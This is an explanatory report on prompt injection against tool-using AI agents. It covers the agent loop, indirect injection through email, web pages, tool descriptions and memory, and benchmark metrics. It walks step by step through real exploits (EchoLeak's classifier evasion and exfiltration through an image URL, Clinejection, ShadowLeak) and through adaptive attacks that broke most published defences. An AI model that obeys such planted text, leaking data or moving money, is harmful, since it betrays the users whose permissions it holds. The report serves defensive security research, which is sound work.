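# Prompt injection as a baseline design requirement for AI agents that act through tools

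## Tool-using agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as though the developer or the user had written them. In a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs cause actions, and an attack can lead to a payment, a deleted file or a leaked mailbox. No known training method or filter stops the attack reliably, so many developers and security bodies hold that the whole system must be designed to resist it, much as a bank limits how much any teller can pay out, including tellers it trusts.

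### The agent loop

In a fictional example, a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's December invoice. The assistant has tools to read the user's email, send email and send money.

1. The runtime, an ordinary program that the developer wrote around the model, assembles the first input: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
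2. The model generates a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with certain arguments. Here the function is a search of the inbox, and the arguments are the supplier's name and the month.
3. The runtime executes the search. The model has no access of its own to the mailbox; it produces text, and the runtime turns that text into an action.
4. The runtime appends the result, including the full text of the supplier's email, to the input and runs the model again on everything so far.
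5. The model generates a second tool call, to send money, and fills in an amount and an account number from the email. The runtime makes the payment and appends the bank's confirmation.
6. The model generates a closing message to the user and no further tool call, and the loop ends.

Prompt injection becomes possible at step 4. From then on, the model's input contains text written by an outsider alongside text from the developer and the user. At step 5, the model uses the outsider's text to decide where to send the money.

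That input, which practitioners call the context, reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developers use tags to divide the sequence into roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output. Developers intend each role to carry a different authority, so that the model treats tool output as information and never as commands. But the tags are tokens too, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking, so it holds only as well as the model has learned to respect it.

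Ye and colleagues found that the model was poor at recognising roles by their tags, and that a passage's style outweighed its tag. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activations, which role tag surrounded a piece of text. They trained it on identical web text placed inside each tag in turn, so it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

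One conversation on one model is weak evidence, but the same researchers also linked the measure to attack success. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier registered the least confusion about roles to 70% where it registered the most. A further experiment gave stronger evidence of a cause than this correlation does. The researchers reworded planted text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, and average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

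### Direct and indirect injection

The attack is older than these agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was supposed to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction in it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers built applications by joining a fixed prompt to whatever the user typed. He compared the attack to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers protect databases by passing the command and the user's text separately. Willison hoped language models could do the same, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

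Two months after prompt injection was named, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two uses of the attack against GPT-3. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with another. In prompt leaking, the attacker extracts the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs that took little skill to write were enough for both.

In all these cases, a user attacked a developer's application by typing into it, which is called direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in content that someone else's assistant is likely to retrieve, without ever using the application. The researchers showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside the chat. Emails, documents and code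 repositories can also carry planted text. The user has done nothing wrong and may never learn what happened.

The risk to an agent comes from untrusted content, which is anything it reads that neither the user nor the developer wrote, including tool results. A supplier's email is untrusted even when the supplier is honest, because the agent cannot tell from the text alone who wrote it or why.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though Willison (2024) complained that people often confuse the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside a model, whereas prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). A jailbreaker is normally the user, and wants output that the model's makers forbid. In indirect injection the user is the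 victim, and the action may be one that the makers routinely permit, such as forwarding an email. The difference matters for defence because a model that refused every request for dangerous material could still forward a mailbox to a stranger. The categories do overlap, and Ye and colleagues also count it as prompt injection when a user imitates a system message to get past a restriction.

### The threat model

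A threat model states whom the defender trusts and what the attacker can do. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model, and they set out the one they regard as standard. In that model, the defender must protect the integrity of the agent's actions and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. The defender trusts the system prompt and the user's own messages, but not web pages, files, email, tool results, stored memory or the output of other agents. The attacker controls what appears in at least one of these untrusted channels, knows how the system works, including any defences, and can adapt the attack to them. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the software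 that enforces the rules.

Trusting the model in this sense means assuming only that nobody has tampered with it. The problem is that it can still be deceived.

Some tests assume a weaker attacker. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the general families of defence but not which one the agent has or what the user will ask, and sees only the attacks that succeed. This is closer to the position of a stranger who sends an email. The stronger assumption is still better for a designer, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out, and attackers can often work out a defence by probing it. A failure against the weaker attacker is a problem under either assumption.

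A user may paste text from a hostile website into the request, and the system then gives the attacker's words the same trust as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are wrong from the start in such cases.

### Two ways to corrupt a payment

In the invoice example, the attacker might be a dishonest supplier, someone who has broken into the supplier's email account, or any stranger whose message turns up in the assistant's search. The attacker can pursue two different goals.

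In variant A, the planted text adds an action the user never asked for, and the assistant forwards the user's mailbox to a stranger. The assistant may also pay the invoice correctly, so the user sees the expected confirmation and suspects nothing.

In variant B, the planted text changes a value. The assistant searches the inbox, finds the invoice and sends the right amount, as the user wished, but to the attacker's account.

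Security engineers would say that variant A alters the control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Variant B corrupts only the data flow, meaning which values those actions receive as arguments and where the values came from. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction between an attacker who gets the agent to use a tool the user never asked for and one who supplies the arguments of a legitimate call.

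Variant B is harder to detect. A program that compared the tool calls with the user's request could spot a forwarded mailbox, because paying a bill does not require sending email, but variant B uses the same sequence of tools as a normal run. The program also cannot forbid the assistant to take an account number from an email, because the user expects the assistant to find it there. Ma and colleagues call such a request "param-open": the user names the action and leaves its parameters to the content. In an "action-open" request, such as an instruction to do whatever the supplier's email asks, the action also comes from outside. Attacks in their tests succeeded much more often on action-open requests, as expected when the user has told the agent to follow the email's instructions.

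### How researchers score a defence

A defence has to be judged on both attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way. Either number is easy to perfect alone. For example, an assistant that never sends money or email is immune to both variants of the invoice attack, but it can't pay invoices.

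Much of the work on defences takes both numbers from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, with 74 tools across the four environments. Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

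| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The banking tasks closely resemble the invoice example. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to move as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The environments contain invented emails, transactions and files, with slots for attack text. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, and the benchmark uses that sequence to determine which slots the agent will read, so that the attack is placed where the agent will see it.

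When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money moved and to which account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an attack that deceived the agent might also deceive the judge.

They report three measures, and their 2024 results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, show how each works.

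- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. An agent that solves 67 of the 97 tasks scores 67 ÷ 97, or 69%, which is about what GPT-4o achieved.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. GPT-4o scored 50.1%, which corresponds to 315 ÷ 629.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. For GPT-4o it was 47.7%, or 300 ÷ 629.

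Under these definitions, an assistant that paid the December invoice but also forwarded the mailbox would fail the second measure and count as a success for the attacker on the third.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is not capable enough to carry out the attack. In the same tests, Cohere's Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in fewer than 1% of cases, but it solved only about a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack.

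The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes ran several attack texts on each case and counted a success if any one of them worked. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that the success rate of an adaptive attack on its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads a mailbox, since anyone can write to it every day.

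AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of tasks in the benchmark, up from 629 in the first version, so percentages from different years do not always come from the same test. AgentDojo's designers meant others to add new attacks, but many evaluations have used only the attack texts that came with it. Ma and colleagues object that a defence can do well against those texts and still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

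## How planted text reaches an agent and becomes an action

A real attacker, unlike a benchmark designer, has to find somewhere to write text that the agent will later read. Most agents offer many such places, since they are useful largely because they read what other people have written.

### The routes into an agent

| Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | What the user sees |
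|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who posts a comment or buys an advertisement | When it browses or searches | The displayed page at most, without any hidden text |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When a request leads it to search the inbox, or on arrival if it sorts mail automatically | The message, if the user opens it |
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | When it checks the schedule | Usually the title only |
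| Shared documents | Anyone with editing or commenting rights, or who can share a file with the user | When a search returns the file | The visible text, seldom old comments or metadata |
| Code repositories and issue threads | On many public projects, anyone with an account | On request, or automatically when someone opens an issue | The issue, often after the agent has acted |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever operates the tool server | Before it starts on the user's request | Often just the tool's name |
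| Stored memory | The agent itself, after reading something | In later sessions | Nothing, unless the user inspects the memory |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, or whoever has misled it | During a joint task | Usually the final result only |
| Images and screens | Anyone who can put a picture or a window in view | When it opens the image or takes a screenshot | The picture, though faint text is easy to miss |

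A browser shows the user a finished web page, but an agent often receives the underlying text, including passages that the page's author has made invisible. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, lists the methods in use on live sites: text one pixel high or almost transparent, elements marked as hidden, comments in the page's source code, and metadata written for machines. On one site, the planted text was in plain view.

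Many emails are written in HTML, as web pages are, so they can hide text in the same way. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, then ran ordinary and altered emails through an AI summariser. The hidden text steered the summaries. The summariser had no defences, so the experiment is weak evidence about products that have them.

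Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attacker may be able to influence Google's Gemini assistant without any direct input from the user. An agent that sorts mail on arrival or answers each new issue on a software project is designed to run without such input, so an attacker can choose when it runs by sending an email or opening an issue.

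Tool descriptions reach the model even earlier, in its first input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents use tools run by other organisations. Each MCP server supplies its own tool descriptions, so a dishonest operator can plant instructions in them, even in the description of a tool the agent never calls. The operator may also be able to rewrite a description after the user has approved the server. Even an honest operator's tools can return planted instructions. A server that searches a public forum, for example, passes on whatever people have posted there.

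An agent's memory and messages from other agents are indirect routes for an attacker's text, which passes through a model on the way. Some agents save notes for later sessions, such as a user's preferred suppliers. If planted text leads the agent to save a false note, the note can return weeks later with nothing to show that it came from an outsider. When one agent reads planted text on the web and repeats its claims to another agent that makes payments, the second agent receives them as the first agent's own.

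Text inside an image gets past any filter that inspects only text. An agent that operates a computer through its screen takes screenshots, and the model can read any words that appear in them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reproduces real attacks as screenshots and has an instruction at the top for AI agents not to extract the text from them. That instruction is itself web content, so it helps only with agents that obey instructions they find there.

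### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Outsiders cannot use Copilot, but they can email an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, needed only to send such an email to exploit the flaw.

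Their email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. They wrote it as though its instructions were for the human recipient, and never mentioned AI. The classifier did not flag it.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked, but thought it might match passages to a question by meaning. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so they wrote a long one with sections on many everyday office topics. Copilot was then likely to retrieve some part of it whatever the employee asked.

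Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the planted text was in the model's input alongside the employee's own documents. It contained an instruction to find the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address in the answer. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so it could not forward a mailbox as the assistant in the invoice example could. But the address was for an image, and a browser has to request an image from a server before displaying it. That request includes the full address, which contained the stolen data. Displaying the answer was therefore an action that sent data out, although nobody had listed it among Copilot's tools.

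Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed external links and images from its answers, but not those written in a less common notation. The Copilot page also let the browser load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address a caller supplied. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

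The employee would have noticed a broken image at most. The planted text also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer gave no clue to its source. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or follow a link. In *EchoLeak*, an academic study of the case, Reddy and Gujral (2025) still assume that the victim occasionally uses Copilot.

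Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Neither knew of any affected customer, so EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

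Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation": text from an untrusted source leads the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it. The outsider had no permission to read anything, but Copilot had the employee's permissions and used them for the outsider. Aim Security sells a product against this kind of attack, so its broader claims call for some caution, but Microsoft's severity score and repair confirm the flaw.

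The link filter and the list of domains failed because of specific flaws that a programmer could fix. The classifier's failure is harder to fix, because a malicious request phrased for a human reader looks much like ordinary business mail.

A second demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a similar route into ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent the user had connected to Gmail and the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, hidden text in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test. The request left from the service's own machines, so the victim's employer could not have detected it by monitoring the computers in its building.

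### Cases from 2026

In the clearest case of real harm, an attacker got in through the title of a bug report. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers report five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to respond to new issues on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run any command on its machine. The runtime also copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The attacker's words therefore arrived as part of the developer's own request, so even a model that respected role tags perfectly would have treated them as the developer's.

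Khan, a security researcher, tested the flaw on a copy of the project. In every attempt, a suitably worded title led the agent to install a package that Khan controlled. Installing a package can run a bundled script that the model has no chance to inspect.

That machine held little worth stealing, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could tamper with the cache, wait for the nightly job to load it, and copy the tokens that authorise publication, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

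Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to get a response without success, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the npm token that Cline should have deleted to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages.

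Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Khan only presumes that the attacker used the flaw in the triage agent. Other accounts support this. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a specific issue whose title contained an injection. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), as summarized on the site Plushcap, also traces the vulnerability to the triage workflow. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, so someone had probably got in before the article appeared.

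Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by the security news site The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The attacker chose to install OpenClaw but could have used the same token to distribute malware.

Cline had given its agent far more access than the job required, but coding agents from much larger companies had a related weakness. In a demonstration called "Comment and Control", the researcher Aonan Guan described how an attacker could take over three of them by planting text in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), issues and comments. The three were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to Cyber Security News' *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker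 could steal passwords and keys from the environment where the agent ran.

In a third case, Unit 42 found hidden text on a page that advertised "military" sunglasses at a fake discount. The text was aimed at AI systems that screen ads, and it said a compliance team had already approved the ad. The scam and the attempt to deceive the reviewer were real, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against a deployed ad-checking system.

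### What researchers have found on the open web

Searches of public websites have found a good deal of planted text, most of it crude. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. A program first picked out pages that contained stock phrases from prompt injections. Most of the matches were in articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to flag phrases that looked out of place given the page's subject, and people checked the results.

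Many of the genuine injections Google found were pranks, such as an instruction to adopt a different tone. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to add context to their summaries, recommend the owner's business, or stay away. One owner who wanted them to stay away lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion example it gave was unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

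Even so, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase does not show how common such pages are.

Sewani published Forcepoint's ten examples in the same week. Two are meant to get money. One of these gives full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other leads to a donation link. Another example contains a command to delete what looks like a backup directory. Others are hard to take seriously. One includes a request for a poem about corn, another would fill the summary with the word "cows", and a third is labeled "AI funnies".

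Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the report documents only the planted text, not any agent obeying it. Sewani also treats shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. It could be, but people copying a well-known phrase would produce the same pattern, and Forcepoint had searched for such phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

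Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for writing and hiding planted text, and considers the attack "actively weaponized". Its evidence is also mainly of attempts. It ranks their severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which attempts succeed. Its collection and Forcepoint's both include the same $5,000 PayPal page, so adding them together would count that page twice.

The attacks may seem unsophisticated partly because of how Google and Forcepoint searched for them. Both looked for phrases that address an AI openly or tell it to ignore its instructions. The EchoLeak email did neither, so similar text on a website would probably have escaped both searches. Neither search covered private mailboxes, and Common Crawl omits most social media. The scans are good evidence that many people are experimenting, but they tell us little about what a careful attacker is doing. In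 *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

### What turns a misled model into a serious incident

An agent's permissions limit the damage planted text can do. If an assistant can only summarise pages, the worst the PayPal instructions can cause is a strange summary. The same text could cost the user $5,000 if the agent has a saved payment card. To steal private data, an attacker needs an agent that can both read the data and send it out, as Copilot could.

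An agent can have more access than a list of its tools suggests. Khan notes that Cline had restricted the triage agent's GitHub token, and that the only secret directly exposed to the agent was a key for using Claude. Going by those permissions, an attacker who took over the agent could have run up Cline's bill with Anthropic. But the shared cache also gave the agent an unintended path to the release process. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and write files, neither of which it needed to sort bug reports.

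An attack can outlast the session in which it began. If the invoice assistant saves a false account number to its memory as the supplier's, it may use that number every month until the user finds and removes the saved note, even if the user has long since deleted the email. Cline's cache was ordinary build storage rather than an agent's memory, but files that one job left there could similarly take over another job hours later. The stolen token remained valid for eight days after Cline had removed the vulnerable agent.

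Planted text can also spread if an agent can write where other agents read. An email assistant that sends a message containing the attacker's instructions to everyone in the address book exposes each recipient's assistant to the same attack. Greshake and colleagues included this kind of worm among the threats in their 2023 paper. The Cline attacker misled one agent in order to tamper with a second and install a third. Only the first step relied on prompt injection, and ordinary software carried out the rest as its installer specified.

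## What model training and filters achieve

An agent could safely keep all its tools if its model could ignore planted instructions, or if a filter could remove them before the model read them. Developers have tried both, using prompts, training and detectors. These defences all depend on distinguishing text the model should obey from text it should only work on, which language models do poorly.

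### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this distinction. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add an unrelated request x, which they call a probe, to one input or the other and compare the responses:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

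D measures how much the two sets of likely responses differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A good model answers the probe when it is part of the instruction but not when it is part of the data, so its score is high. A model that joined its two inputs into one would score zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one case, the model has to classify the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the response contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is:

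score = probes answered in the instruction but not in the data ÷ probes answered in the instruction

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 such cases. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it answered about four in five of the probes it should have treated as data. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the researchers suspect that small models scored higher because they struggled to do two tasks at once.

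The test was harsh in one respect. It used the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data, although developers train models to obey users. When the researchers told GPT-4 explicitly which block to obey, its score rose to 95.3%. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, since it had generated much of the test set, and it still answered hundreds of probes it had been told to ignore. The seven open-weight models improved less from prompting:

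| Treatment | Average separation score | Average share of probes answered in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best handwritten prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, nearly solved the separation problem but made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. Llama-2 answered 83.3% of the probes in its instructions before fine-tuning and 16.5% after.

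These models are now old, but researchers still use the test. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into the model itself, relies on it. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against adaptive attacks, warns that searching the response for a word can make a model look worse than it is, because the word may occur inside another word or the model may quote the planted request without obeying it.

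### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

The easiest defence is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining. In spotlighting, the runtime marks untrusted text, for instance by putting special delimiters around the supplier's email, and the prompt tells the model to treat the marked text as data. In prompt sandwiching, the runtime repeats the user's request after the untrusted text as a reminder. But the model's output still determines what the agent does, and the model may follow an email that presents the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own.

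To train a model on an instruction hierarchy, developers fine-tune it to follow higher-ranking messages when instructions conflict, so that the system prompt outranks text in a tool result. OpenAI used this method in GPT-4o mini.

StruQ is a defense that uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data section. A filter strips these tokens from incoming text so that an outsider cannot forge the boundary by typing them. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known handwritten attacks on StruQ succeed close to 0% of the time, while attacks written with GCG succeed about 60% of the time. GCG is an algorithm that uses the model's weights to find more effective wording token by token.

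SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to the same contaminated input, teaching it to prefer the response that does the user's task over the one that obeys the planted text. *SecAlign* (2024) reports that optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models, and less than a quarter as often with SecAlign as with StruQ. The paper takes this as a hint that secure language models may be possible.

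### Detectors

A detector screens text for planted instructions, usually before the agent's model reads it. Most detectors are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from Protect AI all work this way. If the detector flags the supplier's email, the runtime can withhold it.

Some detectors instead look for signs that the text has changed a model's behaviour. Attention Tracker examines which parts of the input a model attends to and flags text that draws attention away from the user's instruction. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behaviour. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the content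 it read probably caused the call.

A detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and a single measure of accuracy can hide both problems. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that PromptGuard flagged every contaminated text on one benchmark, but also 89% of the clean ones. Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on two benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks on one of them. It still scored perfectly on both by the measure its designers had used, which shows only whether a detector ranks contaminated texts as more suspicious than clean ones. A detector also needs a threshold to decide which texts to block, and Attention Tracker's was wrong for the benchmark where it missed 69% of attacks.

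False alarms are a problem for an agent that has to read a lot of other people's text. Ma and colleagues found that, with no attack under way, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because the filters removed harmless content that the agents needed. For example, an invoice is a request to pay, so a filter that reacts to instructions may well withhold an emailed invoice that the user asked for.

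### Results against adaptive attacks

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mainly measured whether an attacker could get the model to print one fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues repeated the tests with many combinations of user task and attacker task, and also adapted the attack to the two defences' reserved tokens. The table shows how well the model performed the attacker's task on two benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1.

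| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.52 and 0.46 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.88 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06 and 0.14 | 0.24 and 0.72 | 0.46 and 0.88 |

Both defences did well against handwritten attacks, and SecAlign kept some of its advantage on the first benchmark even after the attacks were adapted. The results for optimised attacks come from only 50 cases on one benchmark and 25 on the other, and these attacks need the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. However, the handwritten attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini without any optimisation, scoring 0.68 and 0.75 despite the model's training on an instruction hierarchy.

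Jia and colleagues also dispute the claim that StruQ and SecAlign preserve a model's general ability. On the first benchmark, performance on ordinary tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The defenses' designers had compared their models with an older and quite different one, which could hide such a loss.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test of twelve published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. Most had been published with attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

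Their attacks all work by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring the results, and using the best candidates to write new ones. In the version they used most against agents, one language model wrote the candidates and another graded them on a scale of 1 to 10. They ran it on 80 cases from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries per case. The results below compare it with a fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark. The utility figures cover all of AgentDojo's user tasks.

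| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
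| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so every setup would have received a perfect score in a conventional test. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. PIGuard resisted attacks best on that model, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it.

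Training against known attacks did not help much either. The researchers broke StruQ in every case they tried. The fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later and larger relative of SecAlign, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers compare this to earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, but generating fresh attacks against the model throughout its training did help.

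Some of the defences relied on the attacker lacking certain information. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B without any knowledge of the defence. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, the success rate rose to 95%.

Human attackers did even better than the automated attack. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, participants collectively beat every defence and model in the 29 scenarios that the automated attack also faced, while the automated attack beat 69% of those scenarios. This comparison favours the humans because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 beat 75%.

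Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they gave their attackers extensive feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. Ma and colleagues' weaker attacker saw only its successes and could revise its attack over six rounds. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with revision. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean incoming text, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, success against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. The detectors are therefore more effective against an attacker with little information, though the GPT-4o mini results are poor for an agent that can send money.

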